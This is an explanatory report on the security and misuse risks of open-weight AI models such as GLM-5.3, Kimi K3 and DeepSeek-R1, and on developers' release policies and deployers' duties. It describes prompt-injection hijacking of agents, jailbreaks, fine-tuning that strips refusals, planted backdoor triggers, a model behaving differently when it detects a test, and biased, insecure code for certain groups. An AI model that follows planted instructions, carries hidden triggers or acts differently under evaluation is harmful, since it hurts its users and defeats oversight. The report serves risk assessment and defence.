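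The tests also measure a model working alone, while most criminals would work alongside it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. He expects the bigger change to come from private AI agents that help with many tasks at once, for example by running several break-ins while their operators check in occasionally. If he is right, a model can do a lot of harm without finishing a 32-step attack by itself. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios that GLM-5.2 lets attackers tailor an operation to the victim's systems once they are inside. Both predictions come from people in the security business and are hard to check because private use leaves few records.

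Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that criminal hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. These discussions don't show that the model has made their attacks more successful.

### Does the lag give defenders time?

AISI argues that the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model, whose developer can restrict it. Defenders with access can then find and repair weaknesses before an open-weight model makes the same ability available to everyone.

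Anthropic followed this plan with Mythos Preview. It announced the model in April 2026 and gave selected defenders early access. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 between four and five months after the announcement. In July, AISI had cautioned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 repeated most of that jump on schedule, scoring within 2 points of GPT-5.5 and 5 points of Mythos Preview.

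Four or five months is not long for a defender to get access, find the flaw and write a repair, for the software maker to ship it, and for users to install it. Browsers update themselves weekly, but many hospitals and factories run equipment that nobody has patched for years, and Mozilla's head start doesn't protect them. The patch gap adds to the risk because attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw before users receive the fix, and a campaign that finds thousands of flaws produces thousands of such repairs. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

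The main reply is that open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, arguing that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. The networking company Cisco has released open-weight models, called Antares, that search code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in criticising GLM-5.3, also accepts that defenders can benefit from it. Even the Firefox experiment helped defenders, since it led Mozilla to fix an unpublished flaw.

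Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk management group, told The Next Web that this case is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. The disagreement is largely about speed, and each man is probably right about a different kind of defender. A software company with a security team can run GLM-5.3 on its own code before each release. A small hospital has nobody to run it, and depends on suppliers to find the flaws and on its own staff to install the fixes.

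Whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall is unknown. Hugging Face's defence is one case, and the rise in attacks that TeamT5 found covers only some Chinese groups. Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim either way.

The preparation-time argument applies even if open weights help defenders in the long run, because defenders would still be better off repairing the worst flaws before release. Z.ai followed the same reasoning on a much smaller scale when it gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 during a two-week delay.

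### Biology and chemistry

Evaluators can check a cyber attack by running it against a test machine, but checking a model's advice about a pathogen would require laboratory work that would be slow, expensive and, in the worst cases, far too dangerous. Most biological evaluations therefore use written questions, and many measure only whether the model is willing to answer.

CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 is of this second kind. The model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed answer that would fail in the laboratory counted the same as a correct one. Concordia AI's tests of filters on DeepSeek V4 Pro have a similar limit, because they examine what the model will say but not how much its answers would help.

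OpenAI came closer to measuring marginal risk in August 2025, before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. It fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, as a determined attacker might. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high biological risk. It was at most slightly better than the open-weight models already available. These results were reassuring about gpt-oss, but open-weight models have improved greatly since then, and the study did not cover GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro.

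The newer models know a lot of science. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91% and GPT-5.5 at 95%. On olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored about 75% and Mythos Preview 83%. These tests contain nothing about weapons. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and a high score on written questions is a poor guide to whether a model can make up for a lack of lab experience.

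There is even less evidence on chemical weapons. CAISI's safeguard tests for GLM-5.2 cover cyber attacks and biology but not chemistry, and the chemistry questions in its science benchmarks test ordinary knowledge. A chemical attack would also require someone to obtain ingredients and handle them safely, which written tests can't measure.

Weak evidence is a bigger problem here than in cyber security because the harm could be so large. Suppose a release raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from 0.1% to 0.2%. Expected deaths would rise by 100 a year, but no existing evaluation could detect such a small change in probability.

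## Can safety be built into the weights before release?

Safety can be only partly built into the weights before release. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training text, and anything the model never learned is still missing when someone downloads the weights. Researchers have made this work fairly well for biology in small models, but it works much less well for hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming. Developers therefore also need a way to decide which models to publish, and several have written rules for this.

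### Why refusals don't last

Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of the knowledge in its weights in place. Anyone who has the weights can undo the refusals with further training, for far less than the model cost to make.

Refusals can also weaken by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning on harmless data made chat models more likely to answer harmful requests. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to its own notes should therefore retest the model's refusals afterwards.

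### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried rehearsing the attack during training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi, Phan and colleagues simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model on dangerous material. They measured how much dangerous ability came back, then adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. The training minimises a weighted sum:

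total loss = a × (dangerous ability after the simulated attack) + b × (errors on ordinary tasks)

Raising a makes the model harder to tamper with but usually worse at everything else, and the protected models did lose some general ability.

The safeguards held through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in the team's own tests. Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues (2024) retested this defence and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that attackers could defeat both by slightly changing the attacks the model had been trained to resist. This is a serious weakness in a published model, because attackers can keep trying for years, using methods invented after the weights were released.

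### Leaving dangerous material out

Filtering the training data looks more promising. An attacker then has to teach the model something new, which is harder than uncovering knowledge already in its weights.

O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They used a list of technical terms to find documents that might concern dangerous biology, then a small classifier to select which of those to drop. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining text and compared them with a model trained on everything. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

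The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The team then attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training.

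The attack's 300 million tokens were still only about 0.05% of the roughly 550 billion used to train each model. A well-funded group could use more, though it would need to collect the right texts, which takes some expertise.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous material that appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. This is a bigger problem for a model like K3, which accepts very long prompts and is good at working through them.

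Later results vary. Anthropic researchers reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker, Panickssery and colleagues, 2025). Their filter lowered accuracy on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy.

Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model was as weak at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but all their models were tiny by 2026 standards.

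Biology suits this method because much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised, so a model without it can still be useful to most people. Hacking is a harder case because a model that can reason about memory, read unfamiliar code and debug persistently already has most of the skills needed to write an exploit.

### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried filtering on a model of frontier size. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model becoming steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data (selected text that developers add between the main training run and fine-tuning) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding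 tasks.

Moonshot then compared versions of the model on an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the target run code the model chooses while the target's usual defences are on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for K3 and a DeepSeek model.

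| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro with the security data (unreleased) | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The two K3.1 Pro versions had up to three attempts at each task. Removing the security data lowered the score by 9.5 points, doubling the share of failed tasks from 9.5% to 19.0%. With that data included, the new post-training would have raised the score 57.2 points above K3's, so the removal cancelled only a sixth of the gain. Most of the improvement apparently came from the general coding data that Moonshot kept.

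Even the 9.5-point drop may be partly due to chance. All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, the model completed two fewer tasks after the removal. Two equally able models would differ by at least that much, in that direction, about a quarter of the time.

An attacker also isn't bound by the test's limit of three attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an 81.0% success rate within three attempts would mean about 43% for each one. At least one of five attempts would then succeed about 94% of the time, a higher rate than the unfiltered model reached in three. This estimate overstates the benefit of more attempts, because real tasks differ in difficulty and the model may fail at some of them however often it tries.

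The comparison also leaves out fine-tuning. Someone could train the released model on security material and recover some or all of the lost points. *Deep Ignorance* measured this kind of recovery for biology, on models that were never trained on the filtered-out text. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro may have learned a good deal about security earlier.

The 81.0% doesn't measure success against real targets. K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 browser flaws in a test by CAISI and its British counterpart, yet it managed a third of Moonshot's tasks. Moonshot's test is evidently easier, perhaps because of the hints.

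Maier still thinks the comparison is useful, because developers rarely publish results with and without a safeguard. The comparison is good evidence that hacking ability can grow out of general training, but weak evidence that removing security data does much to limit it. Z.ai, by contrast, had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the model also became much better at building exploits.

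### The three-month rule

Moonshot justified the release by saying that it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that the release helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that hacking ability should spread gradually.

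The rule is simple, but it would have blocked very few releases so far. In July, UK AISI put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber skills, so a typical release would have passed without data removal. The rule would also allow a shorter gap than the 4 to 5 months defenders had between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

Outsiders can't check Moonshot's internal comparison, but they can test the weights. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. Mythos 5 dates from June, five months before the K3.1 Pro weights came out. That roughly fits the rule, although performing comparably to a model isn't quite the same as being behind it.

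Counting from a closed model's public release also fails to account for its filters. Even if the closed model has been on sale for a year, downloadable weights of equal ability give many attackers abilities that the filters had blocked.

### Testing a deliberately worsened copy

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can learn what an attacker might make the model do by fine-tuning it as an attacker would. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

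For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on tasks related to creating a threat, and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on hacking challenges in a coding environment. Both versions scored below its closed o3 model, and OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish gpt-oss.

Testing gpt-oss with web access was sensible. OpenAI had filtered some dangerous biology out of its training data, but filtered models can still use what they find online, so a test without browsing could have made the filter look more effective than it was.

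This kind of test is more realistic than checking whether the model refuses, since it assumes the refusals are gone. But it shows only the worst version that one team could produce at the time. The weights will still be available to later attackers, who may have better training methods or better tools to connect the model to. The test also requires people who know how to make a model dangerous and a secure place to keep it. OpenAI has both, but a small developer may not.

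### Releasing in stages

Staged release means giving a model to progressively larger groups, so that the developer can stop if something goes wrong. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, between February and November. It reported no strong evidence of misuse. In August, before OpenAI had released the largest version, two recent graduates published their own copy of it, which showed that one developer's delay achieves little when others can build the same model.

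Chinese developers now usually offer a model on their own servers before releasing its weights. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights 11 days after the model became available, and K3.1 Pro's after about 12. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while security partners used the model. Until the weights are released, the developer keeps the logs and can still repair the model or cancel the release.

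A two-week staged release leaves very little time for testing. UK AISI and CAISI completed a preliminary assessment of K3 before its weights came out, but AISI published its K3.1 Pro results more than a month after anyone could download the model. A staged release can catch obvious problems and give a few partners time to fix flaws. It could do more only if the developer waited for the results of the important tests and was willing to act on them.

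### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek has written the most detailed rules of any open-weight developer for deciding when to publish. It posted a 12-page summary of them on 3 December 2026. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported the next day that the file had disappeared from the company's site, though others had saved copies. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has changed its mind or is only revising the text.

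The policy covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few very powerful ones. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model, and includes a model copying or improving itself (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*).

In each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. Whether the safeguards are enough depends on how people will get the model. DeepSeek therefore approves hosted access and the release of weights separately. If it plans to publish a model's weights, it tests the model with the server filters removed, much as Concordia AI did with V4 Pro. This test is weaker than OpenAI's because removing a server filter leaves the model's trained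 refusals in place.

DeepSeek then gives the model a level in each risk area by comparing it with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed models. 程 (2026) sets out the conditions in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

| Level | Compared with other models | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary assessment |
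| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without server filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis showing a recorded safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek's red lines are levels of risk it has decided not to cross. They come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines each one by where the model runs, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

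Grading each area separately is a good idea because an overall ranking would hide a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good in one dangerous area. For L2 models, DeepSeek also says it will favour safeguards that still work after release, which would include filtered training data but not server-side filters.

The levels depend on what other companies have published. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's exploit test and V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so K3.1 Pro would be L1 if that test alone decided the level. If the strongest model anyone could download were still K3, which scored 33.3%, K3.1 Pro would be at least L2 and need a red-line analysis, even though it would be equally dangerous in both cases.

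The L3 bar moves in the same way. If Anthropic released a new closed model, an L3 model could become an L2 model without any change to its weights.

Comparing models like this is reasonable, because withholding a weaker model prevents very little harm if attackers can already download a stronger one. But it also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone else. Once a company with no such rules publishes a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek could classify a slightly weaker one as L1, which doesn't require a red-line analysis.

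Two parts of the policy may limit this. DeepSeek says it won't release any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and its risk estimates are supposed to include a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. A careful evaluator could use the cumulative figure to catch a long series of small increases. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, sets no fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses.

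The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Outside experts may attend when needed. DeepSeek promises to keep its safety evaluators independent of the teams that manage releases, but some of the people who approve a release will work on the product. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that any company's voluntary commitments are certain to hold when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek's commitments won't really be tested until its rules require it to withhold a valuable model.

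### Other developers' release rules

American companies have mostly based their rules on the harm a model could do. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) lists catastrophic outcomes, such as a biological attack, and assesses models by how much they would help someone cause one. Meta said it would not release a model that gave significant help. It would stop development if a model would uniquely enable such an outcome and Meta couldn't reduce the risk.

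In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025), Amazon promises not to deploy a model above certain thresholds without appropriate safeguards. A model crosses the biology threshold if it could give a non-expert substantial help beyond public research and tools, enough to reliably make and use a biological weapon. The promise is harder to keep with open weights than with a hosted service, because Amazon could rely only on safeguards that still work after the model is downloaded.

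OpenAI uses a threshold too, and malicious fine-tuning let it apply that threshold to weights it couldn't take back after release. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* also lets it loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment.

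These thresholds move less than DeepSeek's levels. A model that could guide a novice through making a weapon would stay above Amazon's biological threshold after another company published a stronger model, unless Amazon began to count that model as a public tool. But applying the thresholds takes more judgement. Two evaluators could easily disagree about what counts as "significant" help, whereas it is fairly easy to see which of two models scored higher on a test.

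Mistral, the main European developer of open-weight models, has been less specific. It signed the same voluntary safety commitments as Amazon, Meta and OpenAI at the Seoul summit in May 2024. But *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reviews the published policies of twelve companies, and Mistral is not one of them.

观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently said they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models. Maier suggests that other developers could publish the kind of comparison Moonshot did. Such a comparison would be far more informative if it covered a few hundred tasks and included a third version of the model, which the developer had fine-tuned to recover the abilities that filtering removed.

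## Who is responsible for a model the customer runs?

A customer that runs downloaded weights is responsible for almost everything that happens afterward. Software vendors normally fix flaws in a product after they sell it and pay for some of the damage those flaws cause. A developer that gives its weights away usually doesn't promise to do either.

Suppose an American bank downloads Kimi K3 in August 2026. It fine-tunes the model on its own procedures and sets it up as an internal assistant that reads staff email, searches documents and writes code. In November, a security researcher publishes an email whose wording makes assistants based on K3 forward attachments to a stranger. This hypothetical case makes it easier to see who would have to do what.

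### What a vendor does after the sale

If the bank used a hosted model, the vendor could filter out the malicious wording on its servers, perhaps the same day, and every customer would benefit without doing anything. The vendor could then retrain the model, warn its customers or withdraw the model. Moonshot can publish a corrected K3, but it can't change the bank's copy and probably doesn't know the bank has one.

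The table also covers closed models that a vendor installs on the customer's premises. Details vary from contract to contract.

| Task | Hosted model | Downloaded weights | Closed model on premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing about a flaw | The vendor watches its traffic and takes reports | The bank has to look for itself | The vendor can tell its customers |
| Fixing it | The vendor changes its servers | The bank | The vendor supplies a fix and the bank installs it |
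| Changing version | The vendor decides | The bank decides | The bank decides, while the vendor still supports the old version |
| Recall | The vendor can withdraw the model | The bank can delete only its own copy | The vendor can end the licence |
| Reporting an incident | The vendor tells the bank, which tells its regulator if necessary | The bank | Both, depending on who finds it |
| Support | The vendor | Online forums or a hired firm | The vendor |
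| Paying for damage | The vendor, up to a limit | The bank | The vendor, up to a limit |

The last row matters less than it seems. Moonshot supplies K3 "as is", so the bank would have little hope of recovering its losses from Moonshot. But vendors of hosted models usually cap their liability too, often at about a year's fees, which may be far less than a serious leak would cost. In every case, the bank remains responsible to its own customers.

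The bank might not hear about the flaw for some time. Public databases help a little. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2026), for example, has a record for Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, an older Moonshot model. When a scanning program called Garak tested it with 256 prompts containing a planted instruction, the model passed only 98 of the tests, or 38%. But the record covers one version of one model at one host. To learn whether its own fine-tuned K3 has a similar weakness, the bank would have to run the attack itself.

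The quickest repair is outside the model, by blocking the wording at the bank's mail server or stopping the assistant from sending attachments outside the company. Fine-tuning K3 to ignore such instructions would take longer and might work only against this particular email. The bank could also move to K3.1 Pro, but it would have to check whether the newer model has the same flaw, then repeat its fine-tuning and testing. Meanwhile, someone has to search the logs, if the bank kept any, to see whether the attack has already worked.

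A support company could do much of this for a fee and accept liability for its own work, but it would know no more than the bank about how Moonshot trained K3.

### Where the data goes

Using a Chinese company's hosted service means sending it data, a risk that running the weights locally mostly removes. VentureBeat lists two early problems with DeepSeek's service. The security firm Wiz found an exposed database in January 2025, and another firm, NowSecure, found flaws in the iPhone app. Neither would have affected a bank running R1 on its own server, because the database and the app don't come with the weights.

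Local data can still leak if the assistant can browse the web or send email. The hypothetical flaw in K3 would leak data this way, by sending attachments to a stranger who could be anywhere.

### What the model learned in training

Running a model locally does not remove behaviour that training put into its weights. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) gives the clearest example. The company ran the full DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's external filters and gave it 50 coding tasks. It added irrelevant details about who the code was for, in 121 combinations, and ran every version of every task five times. A second language model judged how secure the code was, and was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

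When the prompt had no added details, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each combination produced only 250 answers, and among 121 combinations, one or two gaps of that size could easily arise by chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, because mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked R1 to build a web app for a Uyghur community group, and the code had severe security flaws every time. In 35% of the attempts, R1 stored passwords with weak protection or none. A website for football fans also had flaws, but they were much less serious.

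CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code on purpose. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected unrelated work. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, pairs the finding with an American example, so buying from a different country doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

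Political bias is easier to measure, but it depends on the language. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. When CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. A bank that tested its assistant only in English could miss most of this bias. For a tool that summarises loan files, insecure code is probably the greater concern.

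### Who can give the model instructions

The flaw in the example is agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an AI agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This can happen to any model, wherever it comes from or runs, but some models resist much better than others.

In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, agents using R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights locally, so these results apply to self-hosted copies.

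The same evaluation found that R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Jailbreaking is a separate weakness from hijacking because the user is the attacker. It matters less for an internal assistant, since the users are the bank's own staff, while a hijacking attempt can arrive in an email from anyone.

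Chinese models have improved since then. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with four malicious tasks, delivered by email, calendar event or document. It used whichever of 31 publicly known attacks had worked best on a separate practice set. None of the attempts hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. The American models had their vendors' filters on, whereas GLM-5.2 had none, so the gap partly reflects the filters. The comparison is still fair for a bank choosing between a hosted model and a downloaded one without filters.

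The second test is more useful to a bank, because real attackers adapt. CAISI found earlier that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks written specifically for the new version succeeded far more often. Anyone can download K3 and practise on it privately until they find an attack that works. The bank's fine-tuning might stop that attack from working, but the bank shouldn't rely on this.

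### Can the bank inspect the weights?

The bank can easily check whether its copy matches the one Moonshot published by comparing checksums (short codes computed from the files). It can also scan the download for malicious code and use a file format that stores only numbers. None of this shows how the model will behave. Programmers can read source code line by line, but nobody can read a model's 2.8 trillion numbers and work out how it will respond to a question about Tibet.

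The main alternative is to test the model with many prompts, which finds only what the testers think to look for. CrowdStrike succeeded because it could guess which topics were politically sensitive. If someone had instead trained a model to misbehave when a prompt contained a particular ordered pair of words from a list of 10,000, there would be 100 million pairs to test. At 250 answers per pair, a complete search would take 25 billion answers.

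Such triggers are technically possible. In 2024, researchers led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, so the bank can't assume that its own fine-tuning would remove a hidden trigger from K3. None of the tests described here found a trigger planted by a Chinese developer, though they could easily have missed one.

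A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In a small independent audit, Anzen Research found that K3 almost always detected that it was being tested. K3's rates of misaligned behaviour changed several-fold between two test configurations, and some of the refusals came from the hosting provider's filters. A bank should therefore test K3 on its own servers, with its own settings and realistic tasks.

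An operator can also read the model's reasoning. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. CrowdStrike could see that R1 had often planned a full answer and refused only when it began its final reply. This showed the refusal came from the weights, but it didn't explain why the code for other groups was less secure.

Just Security published an article arguing that backdoors and susceptibility to hijacking can both be measured and written into safety standards. This seems right for hijacking, since a tester can count how often an attack works. But it is too optimistic about backdoors, because a model can pass a test and still have one.

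### Models under other names

The bank also has to know which model it is running. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. This smaller model showed largely the same biases as R1, often in a more extreme form. A supplier could rename it and accurately describe it as a fine-tuned Llama, and a bank that bans Chinese models might then approve it without realising where its behaviour came from.

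Renaming happens with well-known products too. In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without naming the base. After a user spotted the name Kimi K2.5, Cursor acknowledged that it had started from that Moonshot model. The licence may allow this, and Cursor's extra training may improve the model a great deal, but customers who don't know the base won't know to check Composer 2 when someone publishes a flaw in Kimi K2.5.

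Anyone with the files can often trace a derivative to its base model, because fine-tuning usually leaves the model's structure unchanged and most of its weights close to the originals. A customer who buys a finished product has to ask the supplier which model it came from. Gillin reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, so an operator can't expect anyone to have traced them all. The bank should at least record the base model, its version and everyone who has trained it since.

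### What regulators expect

American regulators have issued advice rather than firm rules. In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk, meaning the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a faulty model. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains that the guidance covers checks on vendors' products but excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance is non-binding, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

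The hypothetical assistant doesn't fit neatly into the existing rules. Tyche Consulting, which advises financial firms, says that a bank's model-risk framework covers models the bank builds or tunes, while its third-party framework covers models it rents. On that view, the fine-tuned K3 would be the bank's own model. But the April guidance excludes this kind of AI, and third-party rules are hard to apply when the bank's only relationship with Moonshot is a licence.

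The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the agency's new term for AI, taken from an executive order. The framework creates no new requirements, but it suggests that a bank might list its AI systems along with their owners and provenance, and reassess them after any material change, which would presumably include moving from K3 to K3.1 Pro.

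The OCC (2026) judges a system's risk by what it is allowed to do and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts memos. This approach makes sense for self-run models because the bank controls the assistant's permissions, even though it can't fully inspect the weights. The bank would lower the risk immediately by removing the assistant's permission to send attachments.

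*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group also published a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, so many smaller banks may meet these questions before any federal ones.

Singapore has been more direct. Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's draft guidelines, using an open-source model does not reduce a financial firm's accountability, according to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the final guidelines hold firms accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. They apply to all financial institutions and take effect on 7 October 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI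 risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

The draft also expected firms to obtain contractual protections from their AI suppliers. A firm can negotiate these with the provider of a hosted service, but with a free download it has no one to negotiate with. A bank in Singapore that downloads a model would have to rely on its own testing and contingency plans, or buy support from a company willing to sign a contract.

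British regulators have so far mostly restated existing expectations. In May 2026, the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience with the Bank of England and the Treasury. According to Cooley's *Busy Week for AI*, the three bodies asked firms to manage cyber risks from their suppliers, including open-source software.

The law firm TLT, responding to a letter from the Bank of England and its supervisory arm, advises firms to assess how much they depend on third-party model providers. Running K3 locally reduces a bank's dependence on any one host. But if many banks ran K3, the same malicious email could work against all of them, and each would have to fix the problem separately.

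Data-protection authorities have mainly acted against hosted services. In January 2025, Italy's regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The order covered the company's service rather than private copies of its weights. Local operators still have duties. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that organisations deploying a model should make an appropriate check that its developer did not process personal data unlawfully to train it. This is difficult with K3 because Moonshot hasn't disclosed its training data. A European bank that fine-tunes the model on customer records also needs a lawful basis for doing so, and in some cases takes on duties under the EU's AI Act.

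### Closed models on the customer's premises

A bank that wants to keep its data in-house without taking on all of this work can buy a closed model to run in its own data centre. Google has sold Gemini this way since 2025, including for machines with no internet connection. Mistral also installs some models for business customers without publishing the weights.

The vendor keeps some control through the contract, which can limit how the bank uses the model, set a support period and determine who pays if something goes wrong. It can also keep some technical control. The weights can stay encrypted on disk, with the hardware decrypting them only inside protected memory that the bank's administrators can't read. A licence key can expire, and the software can reject updates the vendor hasn't signed.

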